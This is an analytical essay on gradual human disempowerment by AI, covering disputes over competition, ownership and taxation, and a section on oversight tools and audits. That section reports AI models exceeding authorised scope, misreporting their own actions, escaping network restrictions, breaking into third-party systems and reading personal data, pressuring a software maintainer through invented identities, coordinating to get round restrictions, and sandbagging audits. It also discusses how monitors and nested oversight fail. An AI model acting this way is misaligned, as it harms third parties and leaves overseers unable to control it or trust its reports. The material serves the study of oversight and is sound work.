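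Christiano used the same reasoning against Hanson's example of the twelve-year-old monarch. He argued that the child does worse when the king next door gets smarter advisers, and that competition between the two kingdoms becomes too complex for the child to understand, so the child has to defer more and more. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that a personal AI system perfectly aligned with its user would not remove this pressure to defer.

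The pressure could start before any AI system can do a whole job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against fully autonomous systems. Such a team might outcompete people working alone because it is more efficient, even if its output reflected human values less faithfully.

Davidson replies that the rivals who matter most could agree to hold back. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate companies, and leaders who deal with one another repeatedly can punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

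Suppose two firms agree to let human managers overrule their AI systems. Each earns 6 a year while both keep the agreement, and 4 a year once both have broken it. A firm that breaks it alone earns 9 a year until its rival notices and does the same. If the rival follows after one year, neither firm gains by breaking the agreement, provided each values next year's income at no less than 60 percent of this year's. If the rival takes three years, that minimum rises to about 84 percent. If the firm that breaks the agreement keeps its lead permanently, it gains no matter how much it values future income.

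These figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on whether rivals can see what the others are doing and catch up quickly. Davidson's optimism is reasonable when they can, but less so for thousands of ordinary firms, which cannot easily see how much say a competitor's managers still have. Those firms would need a regulator to enforce the agreement, which would require a government that still responds to the people who want the agreement.

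Kulveit and colleagues therefore also need their last premise, that losses of influence in one part of society spread to others. Companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence governments. In 80,000 Hours' example from culture, media companies use AI to make more addictive entertainment, which becomes a means of persuasion and eventually affects elections. Governments might then do less to restrain the companies. If the premise is wrong, people who lost influence in the economy could still use the state to recover it.

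Davidson doubts that the loss would spread to culture, because as long as people have far more money than AI systems, they would decide what sells, even if machines produced everything. People harmed by addictive products would visibly do badly, and others would learn to copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what consumers want, and gave the example of anonymous accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for small payments. These accounts influence right-wing debate in the United States, including the views of people vastly richer than the posters. Davidson replied that the two cases are not quite alike, because people would own the AI systems that produce culture.

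Another participant thought that money might matter less than either side supposed. If a small budget is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, groups that favour human control could compete with much richer opponents. All of these arguments rest on examples, and they don't establish how strongly economic losses would affect culture.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a more general objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance, conflict and collective action. The links between economy, culture and state can also help correct problems. For example, workers who lose their jobs may organise, change how the public sees AI and elect a government that restricts it. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds, so a mistake in one won't necessarily happen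 everywhere.

Jedlička does not conclude that people are safe, and expects that even the prospect of very advanced AI could cause major social upheaval. The objection is therefore a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues propose countermeasures, including progressive taxes on AI revenue and rules that require human oversight, but they recommend these measures rather than predict them, so Jedlička's criticism of the forecast largely stands. The timing of resistance probably matters a good deal, since strikes lose their force once firms have automated.

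### Whether everyone loses or only most people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose its influence. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of this scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave power with a few people. If human labour loses its value, the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Whether ownership would protect people more widely is a separate dispute. States have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer need, but the officials who run those states keep their positions.

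Davidson finds it hard to see how such people could lose control too. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important governments, and if their AI systems were aligned, those systems could warn them about what was happening. These people would have a strong interest in stopping it and few others to persuade. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power after technical alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The guess comes from notes that Davidson calls "very rough", so the exact ratio should not carry much weight.

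Kulveit replied that the argument depends on what "aligned" means. It could mean that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not terribly bad. Kulveit thinks everyone could still lose influence in a world of such systems. "Aligned" could also mean something much more demanding, such as carrying out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit accepts that the case for gradual disempowerment would not be convincing if systems met that standard, but a developer could meet the weaker standard without coming close to it.

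Kulveit also asked whose wishes a government's AI systems would serve. They might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials would approve decisions that no person really made. Or they might serve a particular person, such as the president of the United States. That would turn a republic into something like a personal dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings, who had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. The department's name still refers to the king, but he now has almost no say in what it does.

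The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is less useful for explaining how that power is lost. As another commenter pointed out, English kings lost theirs in open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost the throne in a revolution. On that reading, the history looks more like a series of takeovers than gradual drift.

Davidson asked why heads of government would not see the problem coming and change the AI systems' goals. One possible answer, based on Kulveit's distinction, is that rules that stop a president from using the government's AI systems for personal ends may also stop the president from correcting them. A legislature or court would then have to make the correction, and it would need to understand the systems well enough to act and agree on what it wants. Davidson is still right that this is a weaker reason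 for alarm when the systems resolve conflicts as well as a fairly competent human official would.

Davidson tried to construct a scenario in which everyone loses, and found it more convincing than expected. The scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI systems for particular uses. The systems do not seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and the firms that use them gain an advantage. People come to believe that letting AI systems pursue their own projects is a good use of resources, partly because the belief excuses what they are already doing. More cautious people start fewer AI companies, and their share of the economy falls. Each person who joins in gains relative to other people, but humanity's total share shrinks.

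This story combines the two routes, since competition drives people to hand over control and AI systems then use resources for their own ends. Davidson thinks its weak point is that the systems have to stay moderately misaligned for years, while people have millions of very capable AI systems working on alignment. If those systems helped honestly, the problem might disappear. If they sabotaged the work, the problem would become the more familiar danger of AI systems that seek power.

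For most people, it may make little practical difference whether a few owners or no humans remain in charge. Growiec and colleagues treat capital controlled by autonomous AI like foreign-owned capital, because for inequality within a country it does not matter which of them takes the gains. A total for humanity can also hide how little most people have. If AI systems held nothing, but 1 percent of people held 90 percent of all wealth, everyone else would share 10 percent, which is less than the 25 percent that people as a whole keep after 50 years of a three-point leak. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that a single measure of human influence does not show how that influence is divided among people.

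The difference matters much more for choosing measures. If misaligned AI systems are taking the influence, oversight and auditing address the cause, and rich and powerful people have good reason to pay for them. If a few people are taking it, the same tools may give those people more obedient systems. Others would then need more widely spread ownership, effective votes, and courts or regulators that can overrule the owners. The people with the most power to adopt such measures would often lose by them.

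If even presidents and chief executives stand to lose, they have their own reason to cooperate. The most useful measures would then be agreements that limit how far rivals replace human decisions, and ways to check that everyone complies. Oversight would still be necessary, but it would have to cover more than individual systems, because the harm in this case comes from how companies and governments compete, even when their AI systems follow instructions.

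## Oversight tools and auditing with AI

A monitor has to tell work from shirking, and a principal who knows less than the agent often cannot. Someone who has never programmed can see that a new website loads, but not that it stores passwords unsafely. Experts may have the knowledge but lack the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what the company's Claude models read, wrote and did. Reading them at one minute each would take about 4,000 people a working year.

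AI can help with oversight because confirming a mistake is often much easier than finding it. An oversight tool can search for mistakes and leave people with smaller questions they can answer.

### Critics, debates and automated audits

An AI critic reads another system's work and points out errors. Suppose a system writes a report with 500 factual claims, of which ten are wrong. The critic receives the report, the original instructions and the sources, and returns a list of suspect claims with a reason for each. If it flags 20 claims and eight of them are real errors, a person has to check 20 claims instead of 500, but the other two errors stay in the report undetected. Planting some known errors beforehand would give a rough idea of how many the critic misses, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

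Developers can train a critic by rewarding criticism that people find convincing. This reward is a proxy of the kind Christiano worried about, because the critic may learn to raise plausible objections to sound work or to skip errors that take a long time to explain.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. Say a company wants to know whether it can cancel an 80-page supply contract. One debater says it can and quotes clause 4. The other replies that clause 19 overrides clause 4 for the first two years. They take turns until the judge decides, and the developer can then train them by rewarding the winner. Because each debater has a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument, the judge reads two clauses instead of 80 pages.

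Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 88 percent right after a debate, compared with 60 percent without any help, and AI judges got 76 percent compared with 48. But the debaters could back up their claims with quotations that the judges knew were genuine. Debaters would have much less to quote when arguing about whether a research plan will succeed. And if both debaters have the same false belief, neither will challenge it.

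Automated audits examine how a system behaves across many situations. A person describes a worry, for example that the system hides its mistakes from users. An auditing agent invents situations where this could happen, plays the user, supplies fake files and emails, and runs each situation many times. Another model scores the transcripts, and people read the ones with the worst scores. An auditor with more access can also search the system's training data or study its internal activity.

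### How well auditors find planted faults

Researchers can measure an audit's success only if they already know what there is to find, so they train models with deliberate faults and give these models to auditors who don't know about the faults. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study led by Anthropic. They trained a model on documents about invented flaws in the software that scores AI answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores.

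Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. The test was small, with one planted fault in one model, but the result is a good argument for giving auditors access to internals and training data.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, then had AI agents do the investigation. A single agent found the root cause about 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 percent. Those agents date from mid-2025, so current ones can probably do better. But the models they have to audit have also improved, and the success of an audit depends on the gap between the two.

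A model can also defeat an audit by doing badly on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which concealed their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on a correct demonstration of the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved the models that were hiding nothing, which made them look as if they had been.

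*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseer becomes less capable relative to the model it oversees. The paper uses Elo scores, which rank chess players by who beats whom. A 400-point lead means the stronger side should win about ten games for each one it loses. Every model has a general score and a separate score for each oversight game. The game score rises in a straight line with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, the model is too weak to play the game at all, and on the upper one, it plays so well that more intelligence doesn't help.

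Engels applied this to nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for a model stronger still. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Oversight game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a party game about spotting liars) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code (finding a flaw hidden in a program) | 10.0% |
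| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the system under oversight is stronger. Debate does much better than the rest, but it still fails almost half the time, which would give little assurance about a bank's or a ministry's systems. Adding steps to the chain narrows the gap at each step but creates more points where the chain can fail. If each of five steps succeeded 90 percent of the time, the whole chain would succeed 59 percent of the time. These results come from stylised games, so the ranking and the downward trend are more informative than the exact percentages.

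### What OpenAI and Anthropic caught and missed

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Inaccurate reporting is particularly serious because a principal often has little evidence of the work besides the agent's own account.

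The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. This resembles the warning from contract theory that strong rewards for one part of a job draw effort away from the rest. But OpenAI had not established the cause when it shelved the model, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

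Oversight worked in this case because the tests caught the fault before it reached customers and OpenAI gave up a launch. But that outcome depended on OpenAI's willingness to do so, since the company ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision.

An alarm is also less useful if the response is slow. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline during training, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

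Anthropic's experience that summer was less reassuring. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic had found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Because it wanted to disclose them quickly, it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed these in August while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in among them.

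In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its intended target unreachable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that the model tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it going. The model then found a third party's machine, gained administrator access with a password stored there, and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process.

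Anthropic then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a sensible check, but a limited one with only four cases, because a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41 percent of the time.

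Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in the reports that accompany its models. Earlier audits had therefore found these tendencies, but Anthropic still ran the models in tests with a faulty connection and without their usual cyber safeguards.

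### The auditor as a second agent

Anyone who uses an AI system to carry out an audit has to judge the quality of its work. Investigators faced this problem after another incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' findings often left out key details or were overconfident.

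Adding a second auditor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each auditor misses 20 percent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of faults get past both. If the second auditor is a copy that makes the same mistakes, 20 percent still get past both. If they share a blind spot that covers 10 percent of all faults, and their other mistakes are unrelated, about 11 percent get past both, nearly three times as many as when all their mistakes are unrelated.

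Copies of the same model do not always make the same mistakes, however. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. When Anthropic reran the incident in a simulated environment, the model treated responses from other computers as signs of a real system only 1 percent of the time, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. It called them simulated 72 percent of the time and otherwise did not address whether they were real. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same responses but given no task to finish, labelled 79 percent of them as real.

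This is good evidence for using a fresh copy to check a working one, provided that the fresh copy does not inherit the working copy's goal and history. An internal research model showed a similar but smaller effect. It spent a long time investigating whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not. It reached the same conclusion in 75 percent of reruns, while a separate copy judged that 66 percent of the evidence pointed to a real environment. But a fresh copy is likely to be much less useful against a fault that training has built into every copy. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the model's training and found no definite cause.

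An outside auditor can also run different tests. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 never carried out the attack when researchers told it directly that its actions affected the real internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, investigated a separate incident from July 2026, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model often continued even after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The two findings concern different situations and can both be true, but someone who had seen only Anthropic's reruns could easily have concluded that a clear warning was enough to stop the model.

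Rival developers could also provide independent tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's models and published the results. A competitor has different training methods and a commercial reason to find faults, though it may hesitate to publish harsh findings if its own models will be tested in return. The 2025 tests also covered only models that had already been released.

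An AI auditor may not be impartial, even if it is a different model from the system it audits. Economists expect more trouble from agents who can coordinate, and AI agents have already coordinated without being told to. In September 2026, the group Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to share answers and get around restrictions during a research task. They were all working on the same task, so this is only indirect evidence that an AI auditor might side with the system it examines.

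### Outside evaluators in the laboratories

A company that hires human auditors can also influence the result by limiting their access or controlling publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working from a single document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could veto the review, but it did not do so or redact anything. Still, reviewers who see only the company's own report can test its reasoning but cannot discover what it left out.

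In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can publish findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the restriction on model design to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies.

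Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while regulators send examiners whether or not a bank wants them. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

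OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with staff from METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire's role closer to consulting than auditing.

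| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of the company's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training data | Two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
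| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Editorial control, subject to redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which matters because a developer may use such a model for its own work well before the public sees it. Transluce will, however, give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see those results. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

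Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

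That reply is partly fair. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise says there are no standards for access or reporting and no settled way to fund the work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it stands to gain if the market for the products it will evaluate grows. The lack of standards also does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

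One early result suggests that invited evaluators can publish findings a company might find awkward. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, even though its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. METR did this work under a separate agreement that predates the embedded programme. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) records that he also accepted that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details could help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks METR had described. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which helps them only if METR has less reason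 than Anthropic to hide bad news.

### Influence outside the audited system

Apollo asks whether a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, which is a question about alignment with the developer. A model could pass that test and still help its developer gain at everyone else's expense. Tests for hidden loyalties look for a narrower version of this problem, in which a system secretly serves someone other than its apparent principal.

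The mining company's AI system, whose accurate advice led to the town losing its clinic, would pass both kinds of test. If a thousand employers each bought a system with a clean audit and then needed half as many workers, every audit could be correct and the workers would still have lost much of their power to strike.

To notice such a change, someone would have to track labour's share of national income, the share of state revenue that still comes from taxing wages, and how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them. METR could not find those figures even with full access to the internal systems of Anthropic and OpenAI.

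## Ownership, taxes and work as economic leverage

Proposals to protect people's economic position offer income, ownership or leverage, and a measure that provides one may not provide the others. Ownership is a legal claim to an asset, which the holder can keep or sell. Neither income nor ownership gives people leverage unless it lets them withhold something an institution needs.

Suppose the government starts paying everyone in the mining town $60,000 a year. The residents may live better than they did on a miner's wage, but they still can't get the clinic reopened, because they have no work to withhold from the company. When they were miners, they could have closed the mine in a day by striking, even though they owned none of the company. If they owned 5 percent of it now, they could sell the shares or vote at its meetings, but the other shareholders could outvote them.

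| Source of income | Can the person sell it? | What can the person withhold? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job that AI cannot do | No | Labour | The employer, at a cost |
| A public grant | No | Only a vote | The government |
| A small private shareholding | Yes | Very little | The market, or a change in property law |
| A dividend from a public fund | No | Only a vote | The government |

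### How much employers still need people

Governments and employers still depend heavily on workers. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). A general strike would therefore hurt the Treasury as well as employers.

The evidence that this dependence is already shrinking is weak. The European study that Growiec and colleagues cite suggests that it is, but labour's share of income also depends on many other things, including interest rates and the market power of large firms. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues for a 16 percent rise in unemployment among early-career workers in roles exposed to AI, but that study measured a 16 percent fall in these workers' employment relative to less exposed workers. If employment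 in the less exposed jobs had grown by 20 percent, a relative fall of that size would leave employment in the exposed jobs slightly higher than before. Young people who miss out on one kind of job may also find another.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes proposals in Congress that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor and improve federal tracking of them. Without such reports, researchers have to guess AI's part in layoffs from job titles and payroll data. Forecasts are no more certain, and a 2026 White House report that Irwin, Wu and Barez discuss gives estimates of AI's effect on world output that range from 1 percent to 45 percent.

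Labour's share of income would be an imperfect measure of leverage even if economists could isolate AI's effect on it. If a firm replaces ten clerks on $50,000 each with one engineer on $500,000, its wage bill stays the same, but only one person can walk out instead of ten, and that person probably has little reason to.

### Tools that keep people in the work

The most direct way to preserve leverage is to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of unnecessary. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. Its "curse" is much the same as the dependence route, in which institutions stop needing people.

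Drago and Laine don't expect human work to stay competitive forever, but they want to lengthen the period in which people and AI do different parts of a job. One reason is that political change takes time, and a country that automates within a single election cycle will have little chance to respond. The other is that a longer period lets many people acquire skills, savings and businesses in the new economy, whereas a fast transition would leave most of the gains with a few AI companies. People would move from doing the work to owning and directing it, and would already have assets when their labour lost its value.

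They suggest technologies such as interfaces that let a person steer an AI system quickly, augmented reality, brain-computer links, and easy ways for a small business to train a model on its own knowledge. They rely partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, so central planners can't collect it. A shopkeeper knows which customers pay late and which supplier can deliver at short notice. If such knowledge stays hard to gather, a shopkeeper with a good AI tool could outcompete a distant company with a better model.

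A tool can complement each worker and still reduce the number of workers. Suppose bookkeeping software lets one person handle five times as many accounts, and the firm's business doubles. The firm needs only 40 percent of its former bookkeepers. Those who remain have more leverage, since one absence stops five times as much work, but the others lose theirs. Whether complementary AI protects workers as a group therefore depends on how much more of the work customers will buy.

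Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that the approach buys much time. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he points out that businesses already have huge incentives to make people with AI more productive, so extra effort by people worried about disempowerment adds little. He also thinks such products may barely extend the period they are meant to extend, because speeding up the economy in general also speeds up AI capabilities. Drago and Laine had praised the coding tool Cursor for keeping the programmer in charge, but Greenblatt does not count it as progress on this problem.

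One of the *Intelligence Curse* authors replied that technology depends more on people's choices than Greenblatt allows, and estimated that culture accounts for closer to 50 percent than 5 percent of the race towards fully autonomous agents. On this view, computers would have much worse interfaces today if Steve Jobs had never lived. Another commenter answered that more than 99 percent of the value comes from replacing people, so a safer but less competitive design would lose.

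Greenblatt has the stronger argument on timing. Drago and Laine based their hope of "at least a few years" on the trend of early 2025, and AI has since advanced faster than that trend implied. But their point about how people use the time still holds. If workers only earn wages during an extra year, they end up in the same position a year later, but they could gain something lasting if they can use that year to bargain for shares or for laws that spread ownership.

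### Whether owners stay in control

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if people's labour loses its value, they might keep control because they own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which people own. If the systems do earn wages, competition should hold those wages close to the cost of running them, because anyone can add another copy by buying more computing power. The systems would then have nothing left to save. Even if they earned much more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent and give it to people.

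A commenter objected that the argument about competition would also imply that companies can never grow. Companies face competition too, but some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain durable advantages. Davidson accepted that wages would probably not be exactly at the limit but expected them to come close.

Taxing machines may also be difficult. Another reply compared it to taxing corporations, which have many ways to present their own consumption as a business expense. An AI system buying computing power for its own projects could record the purchase as investment.

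In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge gives a historical reason to doubt that owning capital will keep humans in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocracies in England and elsewhere held most of the capital and controlled politics. New industries needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats were ideally placed to finance and own them. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries without violence.

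Millidge explains this partly by what landlords knew. The yield of a field was stable and familiar, so a landlord could set the rent to take almost everything a tenant produced beyond subsistence. Landlords knew less about what a factory could earn. If a field is worth £50 a year to a farmer and £500 to an industrialist, a landlord who understands farming but not steam engines might ask for £80, leaving the industrialist with £420. This is close to an agency rent, since the better-informed party keeps gains that the other doesn't know about.

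The new wealth also took forms that the old owners didn't hold. Millidge argues that investors can't solve this by diversifying through index funds, because those funds track established companies and the fastest growth often happens in new ones. If the established companies double in value from 100 to 200 while new ones grow from nothing to 300, an investor who owned the whole original market is twice as rich but owns only 40 percent of the total. The new firms may not need the investor's money if they can expand using a small loan and their own profits.

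Finally, Millidge argues that owners have limited control over what they own. Managers know the business and care about it, while an investor with stakes in a thousand companies cannot follow any of them closely. If the managers are AI systems that work too fast for any shareholder to keep up, shareholders may be owners in name only well before anyone takes their shares away.

The aristocrats in this example lost their position to other people, including aristocrats who became industrialists, so it shows that capital can move from some people to others, but not that humans as a whole would lose it. Commenters also disputed the facts. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another answered that this counts only the families that kept their estates. Nobody had figures for what happened to the typical aristocratic family.

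A more important reply came from a commenter, who argued that people with fully loyal AI systems as capable as any others would be like aristocrats who owned X percent of the capital and also had X percent of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. They would have no information disadvantage and no disloyal managers. Much of Millidge's argument is thus about agents failing to serve their owners, and good oversight would weaken it.

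In reply to Davidson, Kulveit also doubted that people could index an economy in the middle of radical technological change, an objection that does not depend on disloyal systems in the same way. Davidson answered that people wouldn't need index funds, since AI systems could pick investments for them as venture capitalists do for clients today. But a participant who answered for Kulveit noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice. Rules meant to protect small investors and the companies' decision to stay private kept them out.

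Others pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they explain why some people would gain on others but not why AI would gain on humanity. That distinction seems to apply to the whole dispute. If AI systems are loyal and cannot keep what they earn, Davidson is probably right that people as a whole would still own nearly everything, but most people own too little for this to protect them.

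Ownership could even freeze the present distribution of wealth. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that once AI does all the work, including starting companies, and everyone has equally good investment advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate. Someone with $10 million would stay a thousand times richer than someone with $10,000, and someone with nothing would still have nothing. People's relative wealth would then depend on what they owned when wages stopped.

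### Public funds and personal stakes

A public wealth fund spreads ownership by holding assets on behalf of everyone. Alaska has run one since the 1970s, financed by oil and other minerals. The state constitution requires at least 25 percent of mineral royalties to go into the fund's principal, which the government may invest but not spend. Realised earnings go into a separate reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote.

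The Alaska Permanent Fund was worth $89.3 billion at the end of April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. State law caps the yearly withdrawal at 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years, which comes to about $4.0 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. These withdrawals provide more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue, so a larger autumn dividend for residents leaves less for schools and roads.

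*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people qualified in 2026 for $1,000 each, plus $200 towards energy costs. The $1,000 payments total about $600 million, or 15 percent of the withdrawal. Paying out the whole withdrawal would give each recipient about $6,700. To give everyone $60,000 a year at the same 5 percent rate, Alaska would need a fund of around $720 billion, eight times the size of its current one.

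Politicians decide the size of the dividend. The 2026 budget reached the floor of the Alaska House with a dividend of roughly $3,800, which required a supermajority vote to draw on savings. The House passed a dividend of $1,500, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026), and the final figure was $1,000. Ten years earlier, the governor, acting alone, had cut the payment. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the legislature approved a transfer of about $1.362 billion for dividends, the governor vetoed nearly half of it, and residents received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. A senator and two former legislators sued, and the court upheld the veto.

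Alaskans receive income from the fund but have little ownership in the ordinary sense. They can't sell their share, borrow against it or take it with them when they leave the state. They can punish politicians who cut the dividend, but they do that as voters, not as owners.

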